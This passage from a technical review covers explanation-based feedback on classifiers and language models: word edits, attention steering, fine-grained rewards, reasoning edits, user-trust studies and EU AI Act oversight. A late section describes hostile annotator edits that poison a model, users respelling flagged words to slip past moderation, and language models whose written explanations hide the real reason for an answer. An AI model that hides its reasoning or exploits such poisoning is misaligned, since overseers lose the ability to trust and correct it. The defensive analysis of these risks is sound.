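
The last two conditions apply only to systems that retrieve explanations. The condition about new information helps explain why marks on film reviews may add little, since a pre-trained model already treats "dreadful" as negative. Striking out "Muslim" looks more promising because it contradicts the training labels, which support the shortcut.

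An experiment by Hase and Bansal suggests that proxies are hard to remove when they always appear with the feature they stand in for. The training data was arranged so that the correct pair of numbers and an irrelevant pair always pointed to the same label. Explanations did not make the model use the correct pair, and accuracy stayed near 75% on test data where the pairs agreed only half the time. When the pairs were unrelated in training too, explanations that listed both raised accuracy above 99%. These explanations were part of the input, so the result may not carry over to penalties. Still, if "Muslim" and "mosque" always appear together in the training data, it makes sense for a developer to add texts that contain only one of them.

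In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that human rationales also vary in quality. On a reading-comprehension dataset, an ordinary BERT model answered 68% of the questions correctly from the full passage and 74% from only the sentences people had marked, so the marks contained useful information. Yet a standard method that trained one network to pick out the rationale and another to answer from it got 67%.

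Part of the problem was that the method treated every mistake in selecting the rationale as equally serious. The advantage of the human rationales disappeared once the researchers removed about 40% of their tokens, but adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. With strike-outs, marking too many words is probably worse than marking too few, because it removes evidence.

Some rationales were also misleading. BERT answered incorrectly from the rationale alone in 26% of cases, and in 27% of those it answered correctly from the full passage. So in about 7% of all cases, the human rationale left out something the model needed.

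Carton and colleagues then changed the training method. The version that worked best on reading comprehension penalized missed rationale tokens more heavily, selected whole sentences, and tagged the important words instead of hiding the rest. It raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.2%. The best versions for two other datasets gained 1.3 points on fact-checking and 0.4 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, though the second gain was not statistically significant. These gains are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of 36 or 72 variants. Ignoring the misleading rationales during training made no clear difference on one dataset and lowered accuracy on the other two.

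In 2022, Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compared ways of learning from explanations. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) made a broader comparison in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, using four models of 110 to 160 million parameters and six datasets, including HateXplain. They found that whether rationales were enough on their own for a model to reach the right answer did not predict whether training on them improved classification, although they had expected such rationales to be the most useful. Training attention weights on rationales could help with texts from a new domain, notably for BERT, but the results varied by task and model.

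The earlier results they review are just as mixed. Some studies found gains on hate speech and on sentence pairs, but using readers' eye movements to teach models what a pronoun refers to mostly brought no improvement. After several years of work, developers still cannot reliably predict which human reasons will help.

### Edits that each look right

Annotators can also make a classifier worse through a series of sensible edits. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) used human experiments and computer simulations to study how users choose which words a sentiment classifier may use. On average, the users' changes did not improve the classifier, and they could make it worse on new texts by fitting it too closely to the examples at hand (overfitting).

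A word can seem to point to the wrong label and still improve predictions. In a case study of unintuitive features in sentiment classification, Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of "problems", which predicts a *positive* product review, probably because satisfied customers write "no problems". Suppose 100 short reviews contain the word and no other evidence, and 70 of them are positive. A classifier that treats "problems" as positive gets 70 right. An annotator who sees the word highlighted as praise will probably strike it out, leaving the classifier to guess at random and get about 50 right. The edit seems sensible to the annotator, who doesn't see the roughly 20 additional errors it causes.

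Approving a word carries a risk too. A highlight shows a pattern the model learned from its training data. If the pattern is a coincidence but sounds plausible, an annotator who confirms it after reading the same data adds no independent evidence. The software still treats the confirmation as new information and strengthens the model's reliance on the pattern.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, which seems to conflict with this, crowdworkers improved a classifier by deleting words. That classifier relied on very strong shortcuts, and the test used web pages where those shortcuts failed. A typical sentiment classifier may have much less to fix. In the FIND experiments, people who switched off features for clothing reviews likewise improved the classifier by less than one point. Word edits are more likely to help when the developer has independent evidence of a serious shortcut.

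### Detecting bias, training against it and choosing a fair model

Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three uses of attribution scores in hate-speech detection and got a different result for each. They used two collections of online comments, mostly with BERT and Qwen3-4B, a small generative model that they prompted to classify the comments. They looked at words for race, gender and religion, and excluded comments with slurs.

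Their main measure of bias, individual unfairness, compares a prediction with the predictions for the same text about other groups. Suppose the model gives the bakery sentence a 0.80 probability of hate with "Muslim", 0.30 with "Christian" and 0.40 with "Jewish". The average for the other groups is 0.35, so the unfairness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45.

High attribution scores on group words helped identify biased predictions. The researchers took 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race and split them in half by the group word's score under a gradient-based method. Changing the group moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the high-scoring half and 0.09 in the other. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model, was less effective at spotting biased predictions. The average shift was 4.42 points for the predictions it flagged, but still 2.35 for those it passed.

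Deleting the group word worked best for finding bias in BERT, and gradient methods that ignored the direction of each word's effect worked best for Qwen3-4B. The best methods for finding bias were not necessarily the most faithful.

To reduce bias during training, the researchers added a penalty on the scores of group words, much as Kennedy and colleagues had done. The penalty consistently narrowed the differences between groups in missed hate speech, usually with little loss of accuracy. Other measures improved for only some types of bias. The researchers chose the penalty's strength separately for each fairness measure, by measuring fairness directly on held-out comments, so the results don't show that a single model would improve on all the measures at once. The penalty used fixed word lists, so no annotators were involved.

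Attribution scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently did as well as simply measuring individual unfairness on a few hundred held-out comments, which ranked the generative models perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against bias changes the attribution scores themselves, which makes scores from different models hard to compare.

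This last result matters most for word edits, because an annotator who looks at the bakery sentence before and after retraining is comparing two models. The colour on "Muslim" may have faded for reasons unrelated to fairness. Within one model, a strong colour on a group's name is still a good reason to look more closely.

### Tests an edit should pass

A developer can start by deleting the word again. If removing "Muslim" lowered the probability of hate by 0.65 before the edit, removing it afterwards from the edited sentence, or from other harmless sentences that contain it, should make almost no difference. This test exposes a change that affected only the highlight. It will miss a proxy unless the developer also deletes related words such as "mosque" and "halal", separately and together.

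In a counterfactual pair, the developer changes the group instead of leaving a gap in the sentence, and checks that the prediction stays the same. But replacing only "Muslim" with "Christian" would leave "by the mosque" in place, and a model that now relied on "mosque" would score both versions 0.80 and pass. A better counterpart is "My Christian neighbours run the bakery by the church". The set should also include hateful pairs, such as "Keep Muslims out of the bakery" and "Keep Christians out of the bakery", which the model should still flag.

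A model can pass this test and still treat groups less equally on real comments than it did before. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the developers' remedy was to add training comments with the group swapped. For race, this cut BERT's average individual unfairness on matched sentences from 3.17 to 0.50 points. But on real comments, the gap between groups in false alarms grew from 0.50 to 5.88, and the gap in missed hate speech grew from 10.04 to 18.45.

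The developer therefore also needs precision and recall for each group, which IFAN's case study did not report. F1 is not a substitute, because it rose in IFAN's BLOOM test while recall fell. The test comments should exclude any that annotators edited, and some should come from another source.

A second attribution method can show what the model relies on after training, and it should work differently from the one used in the training penalty. When Wang and colleagues re-examined BERT after training it against racial bias, attention-based scores had become much worse at finding biased predictions, especially if the penalty had also used attention. Deletion scores still worked, as did most of the gradient scores that ignored the direction of a word's effect. For the mosque sentence, a developer who had penalized attention could compute deletion scores for every word and would find the 0.65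 on "mosque" that the attention scores missed.

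## Token-level feedback for generative language models

The checks on the mosque sentence compare one probability before and after an edit. A generative language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single probability to compare because it generates its answer token by token and computes new probabilities each time. Suppose a user pastes in twelve reviews of a bakery and asks whether to order a birthday cake there. The model outputs, "No. Two customers found the cakes dry." Different parts of the reviews may have led to "No" and "dry".

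Each word of the answer therefore has its own highlight. A seven-word answer based on 1,500 words of reviews has 10,500 attribution scores, and merging them into one highlight can hide the evidence for a particular word. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends a medicine. The evidence on migraines and on liver damage may come from different source sentences, so a method that finds only one sentence for the whole recommendation could miss the risk.

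Their own method scores each word of the source separately for each word of the answer, and they report 11–23% higher accuracy than earlier methods on two benchmarks. However, it computes the scores using a stand-in for the language model, which predicts the next word by looking up similar passages in the source. The scores can help a user check facts, but the language model may have relied on something else.

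Showing all the scores at once doesn't work well either. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) gave 18 computer-science students a grid of attribution scores for a generated text. The students gave the grid a median rating of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. A second model described the grid in words, but software that checked these descriptions against the scores confirmed only 181 of 204 claims.

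Most users also cannot retrain the model, since they access it through a company's website or programming interface. Their feedback can change the prompt or how the model processes a single request, or the company can collect it for later training.

### Marks on the prompt and marks on the answer

Suppose one of the reviews mentions that a Muslim family runs the bakery, and a highlight shows that "Muslim" strongly raised the probability of "No". The user can correct the model's reason by striking out that word in the prompt, as in the earlier hate-speech example. If only one customer complained about dry cakes, the user can also mark "Two customers" in the answer as wrong. This second mark corrects the text rather than an explanation, and the user can make it without seeing an explanation.

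Fixing one fault can leave the other in place. The answer "No. One customer found the cakes dry" is accurate, but the model may still have written "No" because of the owners' religion, and the user couldn't tell this from the answer.

| Feedback | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Strike out words in the prompt | "Muslim" in one review | The evidence for this answer |
| Emphasize words in the prompt | "The cakes were excellent" | How much attention those words get |
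| Mark words in the answer | "Two customers" is wrong | The model's later training |
| Edit the written reasoning | Change "two complaints" to "one" | The rest of this answer |
| Give an instruction | "Ignore the owners' religion" | This conversation, or later training |

### Scores for phrases and paragraphs

Highlighting phrases or paragraphs makes long prompts easier to read. CafGa, the tool by Boyle and colleagues that gives one score to each group of words, also deals with the missing label. It works as follows:

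1. The user writes a test that turns any answer into yes or no, such as whether the answer contains the word "no".
2. The user splits the prompt into groups of words, starting from sentences or paragraphs if that is easier.
3. The software removes groups at random, asks the model for ten answers to each shortened prompt, and counts how many pass the test.
4. It fits a weighted linear formula, similar to LIME's, to estimate each group's Shapley value.

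This method works with commercial models because it needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires many answers. The full procedure allows up to 2,048 shortened prompts plus two for each group, so at ten answers per prompt, 20 groups could require 20,880 answers. The interactive version uses fewer to keep the wait short, which makes the scores less reliable. If the true probability of "no" is 0.5, an estimate from ten answers will be 0.3 or lower, or 0.7 or higher, about a third of the time.

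In one example, GPT-4o-mini was asked whether to recommend a restaurant that served only steak tartare to a customer who disliked raw meat, and it correctly answered no. Scores for whole sentences highlighted the right parts of the text but had a fidelity of 0.77 on a deletion test. When the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", fidelity rose to 0.96.

In the user study, the four novices, who had no machine-learning experience, rated the tool 3.5 out of 7 for ease of learning, while the six experienced users rated it 5.2. Boyle and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the concepts people had to learn first. Yet the novices rated the tool slightly higher for helping them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8). These are opinions from ten people, and the study didn't test whether the novices had understood the model correctly.

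Once users know which phrase affected the output, they can delete it from the prompt and ask again. Striking out words this way is the simplest correction for a model that users can't retrain, but the same error will return in the next conversation.

### Steering attention to marked words

An operator who runs the model can let users emphasize words without deleting the rest. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced a method called PASTA that changes the attention weights while the model is answering and leaves its stored weights alone. In selected attention heads, the new weight is

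*A*ᵢⱼ / *C*ᵢ if the user marked word *j*, and α × *A*ᵢⱼ / *C*ᵢ if not

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position *i* to word *j*, and *C*ᵢ rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.01. If the marked words originally had 5% of the attention, the unmarked words' 95% shrinks to 0.95%, and rescaling raises the marked words' share to 84%.

Steering only some attention heads worked better than steering all of them. The heads were chosen by steering each one on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keeping those that worked well across tasks.

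Steering raised the average score of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, over four tasks from 67.3 with an ordinary prompt to 95.5. The average was 85.9 when the researchers chose the attention heads without using the task they were testing. Putting asterisks around the important words lowered the average to 49.4. Steering can also make a model less accurate. When the researchers emphasized an instruction to give a person's occupation in a particular format, another model, GPT-J, used the format correctly 91.5% of the time but named the right occupation only 18.6% of the time, down from 25.1% without steering.

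PASTA is slow because it needs the full table of attention weights, which efficient software never stores. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this with a method called SEKA. A transformer computes attention by multiplying a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier word. SEKA changes the keys of the marked words first:

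*k*′ = *k* + *g* × *P* × *k*

*P* picks out the directions in which keys shift when a passage becomes relevant to a question, and *g* sets the strength of the change along them. If *k* is (2, 1), *P* keeps only the first number, and *g* is 0.5, the new key is (3, 1). For a query of (1, 1), the dot product with the key rises from 3 to 4, so the word gets more attention.

One of Li and colleagues' tests measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a new fact than to an old one. In the others, the model had to give a person's occupation or produce a text with gender-neutral pronouns. All scores are out of 100.

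| Task and model | No marks | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 |
| New facts, Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| Occupations, Qwen3-14B | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Pronouns, Qwen3-14B | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| Pronouns, Gemma3-4B | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 81.5 |

SEKA added 0.03 seconds per request on Qwen3-8B, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. But on Qwen3-14B, marking text with asterisks worked slightly better than either method on two of the tasks. Any user can type asterisks, so steering may become less useful as models get better at responding to them.

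The learned directions also matter less in some cases than one would expect from the method's design. When random directions replaced *P*, Qwen3-8B still scored 96.1 on new facts, although Gemma3-12B dropped to 63.1.

These tests used fixed rules to choose the marked words, so the results don't show what people would mark or whether their marks would help. The tests also emphasize words that should count, whereas fixing the bakery bug means reducing attention to a word that shouldn't. A user could mark everything except "Muslim", and PASTA would then cut attention to that word to about a hundredth in the selected heads. But neighbouring words such as "family" may already carry information from "Muslim", which is also a potential problem for Ferreira and colleagues' penalty on top-layer attention.

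### Turning marks on an answer into rewards

Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training makes answers with high rewards more likely. When a long answer gets a single reward, the credit assignment problem returns, because the reward doesn't identify which sentence was at fault.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in a model's answers instead. Workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked facts that were wrong or that the sources didn't support, and noted missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these categories. The reward for token *t* is

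*r*ₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ [*t* ends segment *j*] × *w*ₖ × *R*ₖ(*j*) − β × log(*P*(*t*) / *P*₀(*t*))

The bracket is 1 if the token is the last in segment *j* and 0 otherwise. *R*ₖ is the output of reward model *k* for that segment, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that reward model's category. The last term penalizes the language model for moving away from *P*₀, its probabilities before this training.

The reward model for facts, which has a weight of 0.5, gives +1 to a sentence without an error and −1 to a sentence with one. If the language model writes "The bakery opens at six. Two customers found the cakes dry", and only the second sentence is wrong, the first earns +0.5 and the second −0.5, whereas a single reward at the end would not show which sentence was wrong.

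Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore converted the workers' marks into labels for whole sentences and, for irrelevant text, for parts of sentences. Training on the exact words marked would have meant treating much of this disagreement as correct labels.

They tested the method on T5-large, an older language model, with questions that required long answers. The resulting model had a small advantage over one trained on ordinary preferences. People preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The gains were clearer for particular errors. Marking an answer took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers, while writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

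Leaving out one kind of reward caused new errors. Without the reward for relevance, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 tokens as the model copied from its sources. Without the reward for facts, the model answered directly and made up more of its answers. A developer who collects marks on only one kind of fault could easily make the others worse.

Wu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using rewards from a toxicity classifier instead of people. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward per text, and to 0.081 with one per sentence. The classifier was Perspective, one of the services that flagged harmless sentences in the 2024 audit because they named a group. If the same error affected the rewards, GPT-2 could learn to avoid the word "Muslim".

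Later work has collected more detailed feedback. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlight what they like and dislike in two answers, tick the reasons for each highlight, and then choose the better answer. They can mark the same words as both good and bad. Their instructions are to choose a span as if they were pointing it out to someone, so they again use their own judgement about exactly where it starts and ends.

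*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses a script or another language model, instead of a human annotator, to correct short spans in the text a model writes, and trains the model on the corrections. In one example, the model must reason in Chinese and answer in English. An edit switches the reasoning to Chinese, but the model then answers in Chinese too, so a final edit switches the answer back to English. The method collects new edits as the model improves, so training concentrates on its current mistakes. This repeated loop resembles explanation-based debugging.

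### Editing the model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word of the reasoning becomes input for everything the model writes after it, so an edit could both correct a mistake and change the answer. In the bakery example, the user might change "there were two complaints about dry cakes" to "there was one".

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests edits of this kind. In one experiment, the model had to decide whether to move a file, and the experiment reversed the words in its reasoning about whether the file was locked. When "locked" was changed to "unlocked", an internal measure of whether Qwen3-8B treated the file as locked fell from 8.8 to 2.5, where zero is neutral, and the command to move the file became much more probable.

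But the model still never moved a locked file. When the edit said that an unlocked file was locked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 41 cases instead of 42, and Qwen3.5-9B moved it in all 30. The edits left the rest of the reasoning in place, including any conclusion or plan based on the original fact. Measured by the probability of the move command, editing individual words had only 23% to 28% of the effect of swapping the whole reasoning. The reasoning therefore influenced the model, but correcting one statement was rarely enough to change what it did.

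*Deep Interaction* (2026) proposes an interface that addresses this problem. It found that faulty reasoning usually starts correctly, makes an obvious error in the middle, and then continues with steps that may sound sensible but depend on the error. When a user edits the text, the software records where the change is and emphasizes it to the model. It also removes the later steps, keeping only any section headings, so the model can redo them. For example, a user who changes "two complaints" to "one" would also want the old conclusion removed.

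Another approach lets people edit a description of the model's internal state. *VERS* (2026) uses one component to describe the state in words and another to turn words back into a vector. It edits the description, computes how the vector changes, and adds a small amount of that change to the model's state. It measures how often the next paragraph of reasoning begins with doubt.

| Change to the model's state | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
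|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that adds doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that tells the model to continue | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edits generally worked in the intended direction, and the random vector comparison shows that the two clear effects did not come from just disturbing the model. But at higher strengths, even control edits suppressed doubt. The test covers only the next paragraph, so it doesn't show whether such edits correct final answers.

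A developer who tests edits to reasoning needs controls of this kind. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses language models to change reasoning in several ways, including rewording it without changing its content and adding a plausible but wrong step. If a harmless rewording changes the answer as often as a wrong step does, the answer may be changing for reasons other than the edit's content.

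### Whether written explanations reflect the computation

A written explanation can leave out the real reason, just as a highlight can. Boyle and colleagues cite studies by Turpin, Madsen and others showing that language models' explanations of their own answers are often unfaithful. In the bakery example, the model's explanation might give the dry cakes as the reason for answering no and leave out the owners' religion.

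People may prefer written explanations to word-importance scores. In the 2023 user study of *InterroLang*, which tested small classifiers, 62.5% of helpfulness ratings were positive for written reasons, compared with 42.3% for word importance. A separate language model wrote these reasons from the text and the classifier's label. It had no access to the classifier's computation, so its reasons could be faithful to that computation only by coincidence.

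Sun also treats the faithfulness of written explanations as an open problem. Part of the 2026 thesis uses highlights to guide the writing of more faithful explanations, so word scores are still useful even when users see only the written explanation. Another part tests whether existing measures of faithfulness for written reasoning are reliable.

### Comparing word scores with plain language

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compares three kinds of machine-generated feedback. In its method, iFlip, a language model rewrites a text with as few changes as possible so that a BERT classifier changes its prediction. If the rewrite fails, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback is the classifier's confidence, a list of words with high attribution scores, or a written comment from the language model itself.

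The table shows the percentage of rewrites that succeeded, averaged over film reviews, news articles and two versions of a sentence-pair task. The first two rows are controls, shown for the smallest model.

| Feedback | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-32B | LLaMA3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | | |
| Randomly chosen words | 80.0 | | |
| Confidence | 80.9 | 68.8 | 77.7 |
| Important words, LIME | 74.8 | 69.2 | 75.4 |
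| Important words, SHAP | 77.9 | 69.2 | 74.6 |
| Plain language | 78.2 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| Confidence, SHAP and plain language | 78.6 | 76.6 | 79.2 |

Plain language did better than word scores with all three models, and the advantage was largest with Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that the models changed more than the listed words, often rephrasing whole sentences.

With OLMo2-7B, random words worked better on average than words chosen by LIME or SHAP, so much of the benefit of word feedback may come from prompting the model to try something different. Accurate scores still had some value, because pointing to the most important words instead of the least important raised the success rate by about 1% and required 11% fewer edits.

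The results differed when the researchers used OLMo2-7B's rewrites as training data. A film-review classifier trained without rewrites got 50.1% right on reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning. Adding rewrites guided by plain language raised accuracy to 72.0%, while adding rewrites guided by SHAP or LIME raised it to 90–91%, close to the 91.3% reached with human rewrites. Changing the important words may have given the classifier more precise examples of what matters. On sentence pairs, however, rewrites guided by any of these signals mostly failed to improve accuracy on human-edited examples.

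Rewriting a text to change a prediction also differs from repairing a model. Three people rated the plain-language version of iFlip above two earlier systems on ten news articles, but they did not compare it with the versions guided by word scores. So the iFlip results provide little evidence about whether people would give better corrections in sentences or by marking words.

### What word edits still offer

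Plain-language instructions have probably replaced word edits for everyday chatbot use. They work with models that users can't retrain or inspect, and they need no special display. They can also include conditions that can't be expressed by marking words, such as "Mention the owners' religion if I ask about halal food, but don't let it affect your recommendation."

Marks are still better for showing where an error is. A developer can turn "this sentence is wrong" into a reward for that sentence, but "be more accurate" does not locate the errors. An annotator who marks an error and adds a short reason therefore provides more information than the mark or the reason would alone.

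Users can also check whether an instruction worked by changing a word in the prompt. After the user writes "Ignore the owners' religion", the model may agree and still answer "No. Two customers found the cakes dry." The user can keep the instruction and ask the question ten times with "Muslim" in the review and ten times without it, starting a new conversation each time. If the model answers no eight times with the word and once without it, the owners' religion is still affecting its answers, even if its stated reasons don't mention religion.

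## Overseeing deployed language models with explanation feedback

A user who finds that the bakery owners' religion affects a chatbot's answers can tell the company, which then has to decide whether to change the model for everyone. Researchers testing word edits rarely face that decision, because they recruit the annotators, choose the texts and keep the corrected model to themselves. People giving feedback on a live system have their own interests. Someone whose comment a website removed may strike out the insult in it, and someone who dislikes a group may mark its name as evidence of hate.

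Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider it safer to collect feedback from developers or subject experts than from end users, because faulty explanations can make users lose trust in a product. They suggest that when only end users can supply feedback, it could be inferred from their behaviour or collected in a separate survey that doesn't mention the live product. This might protect trust, but people who don't know which system they are correcting are hardly overseeing it.

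*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats a principle from Kulesza and colleagues that a system should always honour feedback, since people may stop giving it if nothing happens. On a live system, applying every edit immediately would let any user change the model. The company could instead acknowledge each edit and later tell the user whether it led to a change.

### Whether giving feedback changes trust

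*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with 180 crowdworkers each. Over two-thirds of the participants reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person imagined choosing a tool to sort their boss's inbox and read 20 emails that a naive Bayes classifier had labelled as hockey or baseball. Some people saw the three most influential words highlighted. Some could correct the labels, some could name three words that should count, and the rest gave no feedback. The classifier stayed the same throughout, but people who gave feedback expected it to learn from them afterwards.

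The table shows the percentage who agreed that they would trust the model with the emails. Each figure comes from about 30 people.

| What people saw and did | Weaker model (76.5% accurate) | Stronger model (94.4% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights, no feedback | 57 | 90 |
| No highlights, corrected labels | 73 | 70 |
| No highlights, named words | 77 | 63 |
| Highlights, no feedback | 30 | 73 |
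| Highlights, corrected labels | 38 | 77 |
| Highlights, named words | 45 | 83 |

With the weaker model, highlights lowered trust and feedback restored only part of it, though Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe feedback as remedying the loss. Among people who saw highlights and named words, 45% trusted the model, compared with 57% of those who had neither highlights nor feedback. With the stronger model, trust fell from 90% to 63% when people had to name words without seeing highlights. This was the only statistically significant difference between two groups for that model.

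The researchers later applied everyone's feedback to the classifiers. Naming words raised the weaker model's accuracy to 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for correcting labels. These gains differed by less than 0.2 points between people who saw highlights and people who didn't. Most people can think of hockey words without help, so highlights may matter more for a shortcut that nobody would guess, such as "Posting" in the atheism posts. The stronger model gained only 1.4 points from named words, which suggests that products that already work well gain less from this kind of feedback.

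A face-detection study found that giving feedback lowered users' trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 crowdworkers check 90 pictures from what they believed was a face detector. Everyone judged whether each result was right, and one group also corrected the boxes around the faces and was told that the system would learn from this. The results were scripted, with accuracy rising from 70% to 90%, staying at 80%, or falling from 90% to 70%.

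People who corrected boxes trusted the system less and judged it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember an error better after fixing it.

Teso and Kersting's questionnaire, sometimes cited in this debate, tested explanations without letting participants give feedback. Seventeen students watched a program learn to sort tiny black-and-white images in three sessions, and it made the same predictions in each. Without explanations, 35% believed that the program had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels and fell to 12% when they did not. The students therefore used the explanations to judge the program.

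*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) came closest to testing word edits. A naive Bayes classifier labelled textbook extracts as history or computer science and highlighted five words in each. The researchers had altered the classifier to count "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" towards history, so that participants had something to correct. One group only reviewed the results, a second could correct labels, and a third could also edit the highlighted words.

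Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, either in the experiment with 144 crowdworkers or in a repeat with 94 students. With roughly 50 people per group in the first experiment and 30 in the second, both could have missed a small effect. People in all three groups came to think the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. This result is more worrying for oversight, because an overseer who believes a model is improving may check it less carefully while the errors continue.

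The 2026 paper also weakens the earlier image result. According to its abstract, feedback lowered trust in the image task, but its analysis of 107 people found no significant effect, even though some of the data came from the 2020 study. People who corrected boxes did view the detector's change over time more negatively.

### What might reconcile the studies

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the type of task matters. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting the box draws attention to a clear mistake. Which words best identify a history text is partly a matter of opinion, so editing a list of five may feel more like teaching the system one's own view. But whether an email is about hockey or baseball is also a matter of fact, and correcting those labels raised trust in Smith-Renner's weaker model.

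The wording and timing of the questions may explain more. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people *would* trust the model with their boss's emails, when those who had given feedback expected it to improve. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performs reliably, after people had watched it keep making mistakes. Someone can think poorly of the current model and still hope the next version will be better. Smith-Renner's data fit this reading, because naming words raised trust in the weaker model but lowered ratings of its accuracy. If this explanation is right, people may lose the extra trust when a new version is no better.

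More trust is not always desirable, and highlights may help people place their trust in the better model. Among people who named words without seeing highlights, 77% trusted the weaker model and 63% the stronger one. With highlights, 45% trusted the weaker model and 83% the stronger one. These groups were small and came from separate experiments.

### Hostile and careless edits

A few edits can change a model. Under Smith-Renner's 20% rule, five false marks could make even a strong sign of hate such as "vermin" roughly neutral. Ross and colleagues switched a neural network from one rule to another with only 50 marked grids, and IFAN's classifier got much worse after training only on edits from people trying to help. None of these experiments included an attacker, so they don't show how much damage a determined one could do.

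Careless edits are likely to be more common. Honeycutt and colleagues excluded 10 of the 104 students in their 2026 study because they too often misjudged whether the classifier was right, even though the task only required them to tell history from computer science.

The highlights can help an attacker who never submits an edit. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) warns that people can request explanations for many invented inputs and use them to reverse-engineer or game a model. A user who sees "vermin" highlighted in a blocked comment may write "v3rmin" next time. The paper suggests adding random noise or replacing exact numbers with vaguer terms, but noise would also mislead honest annotators.

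Each of the usual safeguards stops a different kind of damage.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Changes by anonymous visitors | A bad edit from an approved annotator |
| Review by several people | One person's slip or grudge | A coordinated group, or a mistake that most people make |
| Held-out tests | The release of a model that does worse on the tested texts | Harm to words or groups missing from the tests |
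| Logs | Uncertainty about who changed what | The harmful edit itself, until someone investigates |
| Rollback | Lasting damage | Wrong decisions made before anyone notices |

IFAN restricts feedback to people with an annotator or developer account, which keeps out casual vandals. Review by several people helps most when software assigns the reviewers at random. If 10% of a large pool are hostile and three people vote on each edit, hostile reviewers will have a majority in about 2.8% of cases. If reviewers can choose which edits to judge, a few hostile reviewers could agree to approve the same edit.

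A held-out test can easily miss an attack on a rare word. If a slur appears in five of 10,000 test comments, a model that misclassifies all five loses only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. The developer therefore has to test the model on texts that contain the edited word, including hateful ones that it should still flag.

Logs and rollback work best together because a developer who has switched off an adapter can use the log to retrain it without the hostile edits. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also recommend letting people check and change their feedback before it takes effect, which would catch some mistakes with little effort.

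### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. They should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

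The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not comment moderation. Suppose a screening tool rejects someone who was treasurer of a Muslim students' society and highlights "Muslim" as a reason. The highlight could help a recruiter interpret the result and notice the fault. But striking out the word would not reverse the rejection, because the edit affects only a later version of the model. The recruiter needs a separate way to overrule the tool now, and someone needs a way to switch it off.

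Mosca's thesis, submitted before the Act became law, presents editing explanations as a way for annotators to control deployed models, and therefore as a form of human oversight. This is reasonable if control means influencing a model's future behaviour. But Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to control the decision in front of them, which editing the words in an explanation doesn't let them do.

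Highlights could make automation bias worse. In Ghai and colleagues' study, explanations made people who had done badly during practice more likely to accept wrong predictions. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Feedback from lay users can alert these people to a problem but can't replace them. Article 15 requires protection against data poisoning where relevant, so a company that lets the public edit its model has more to protect.

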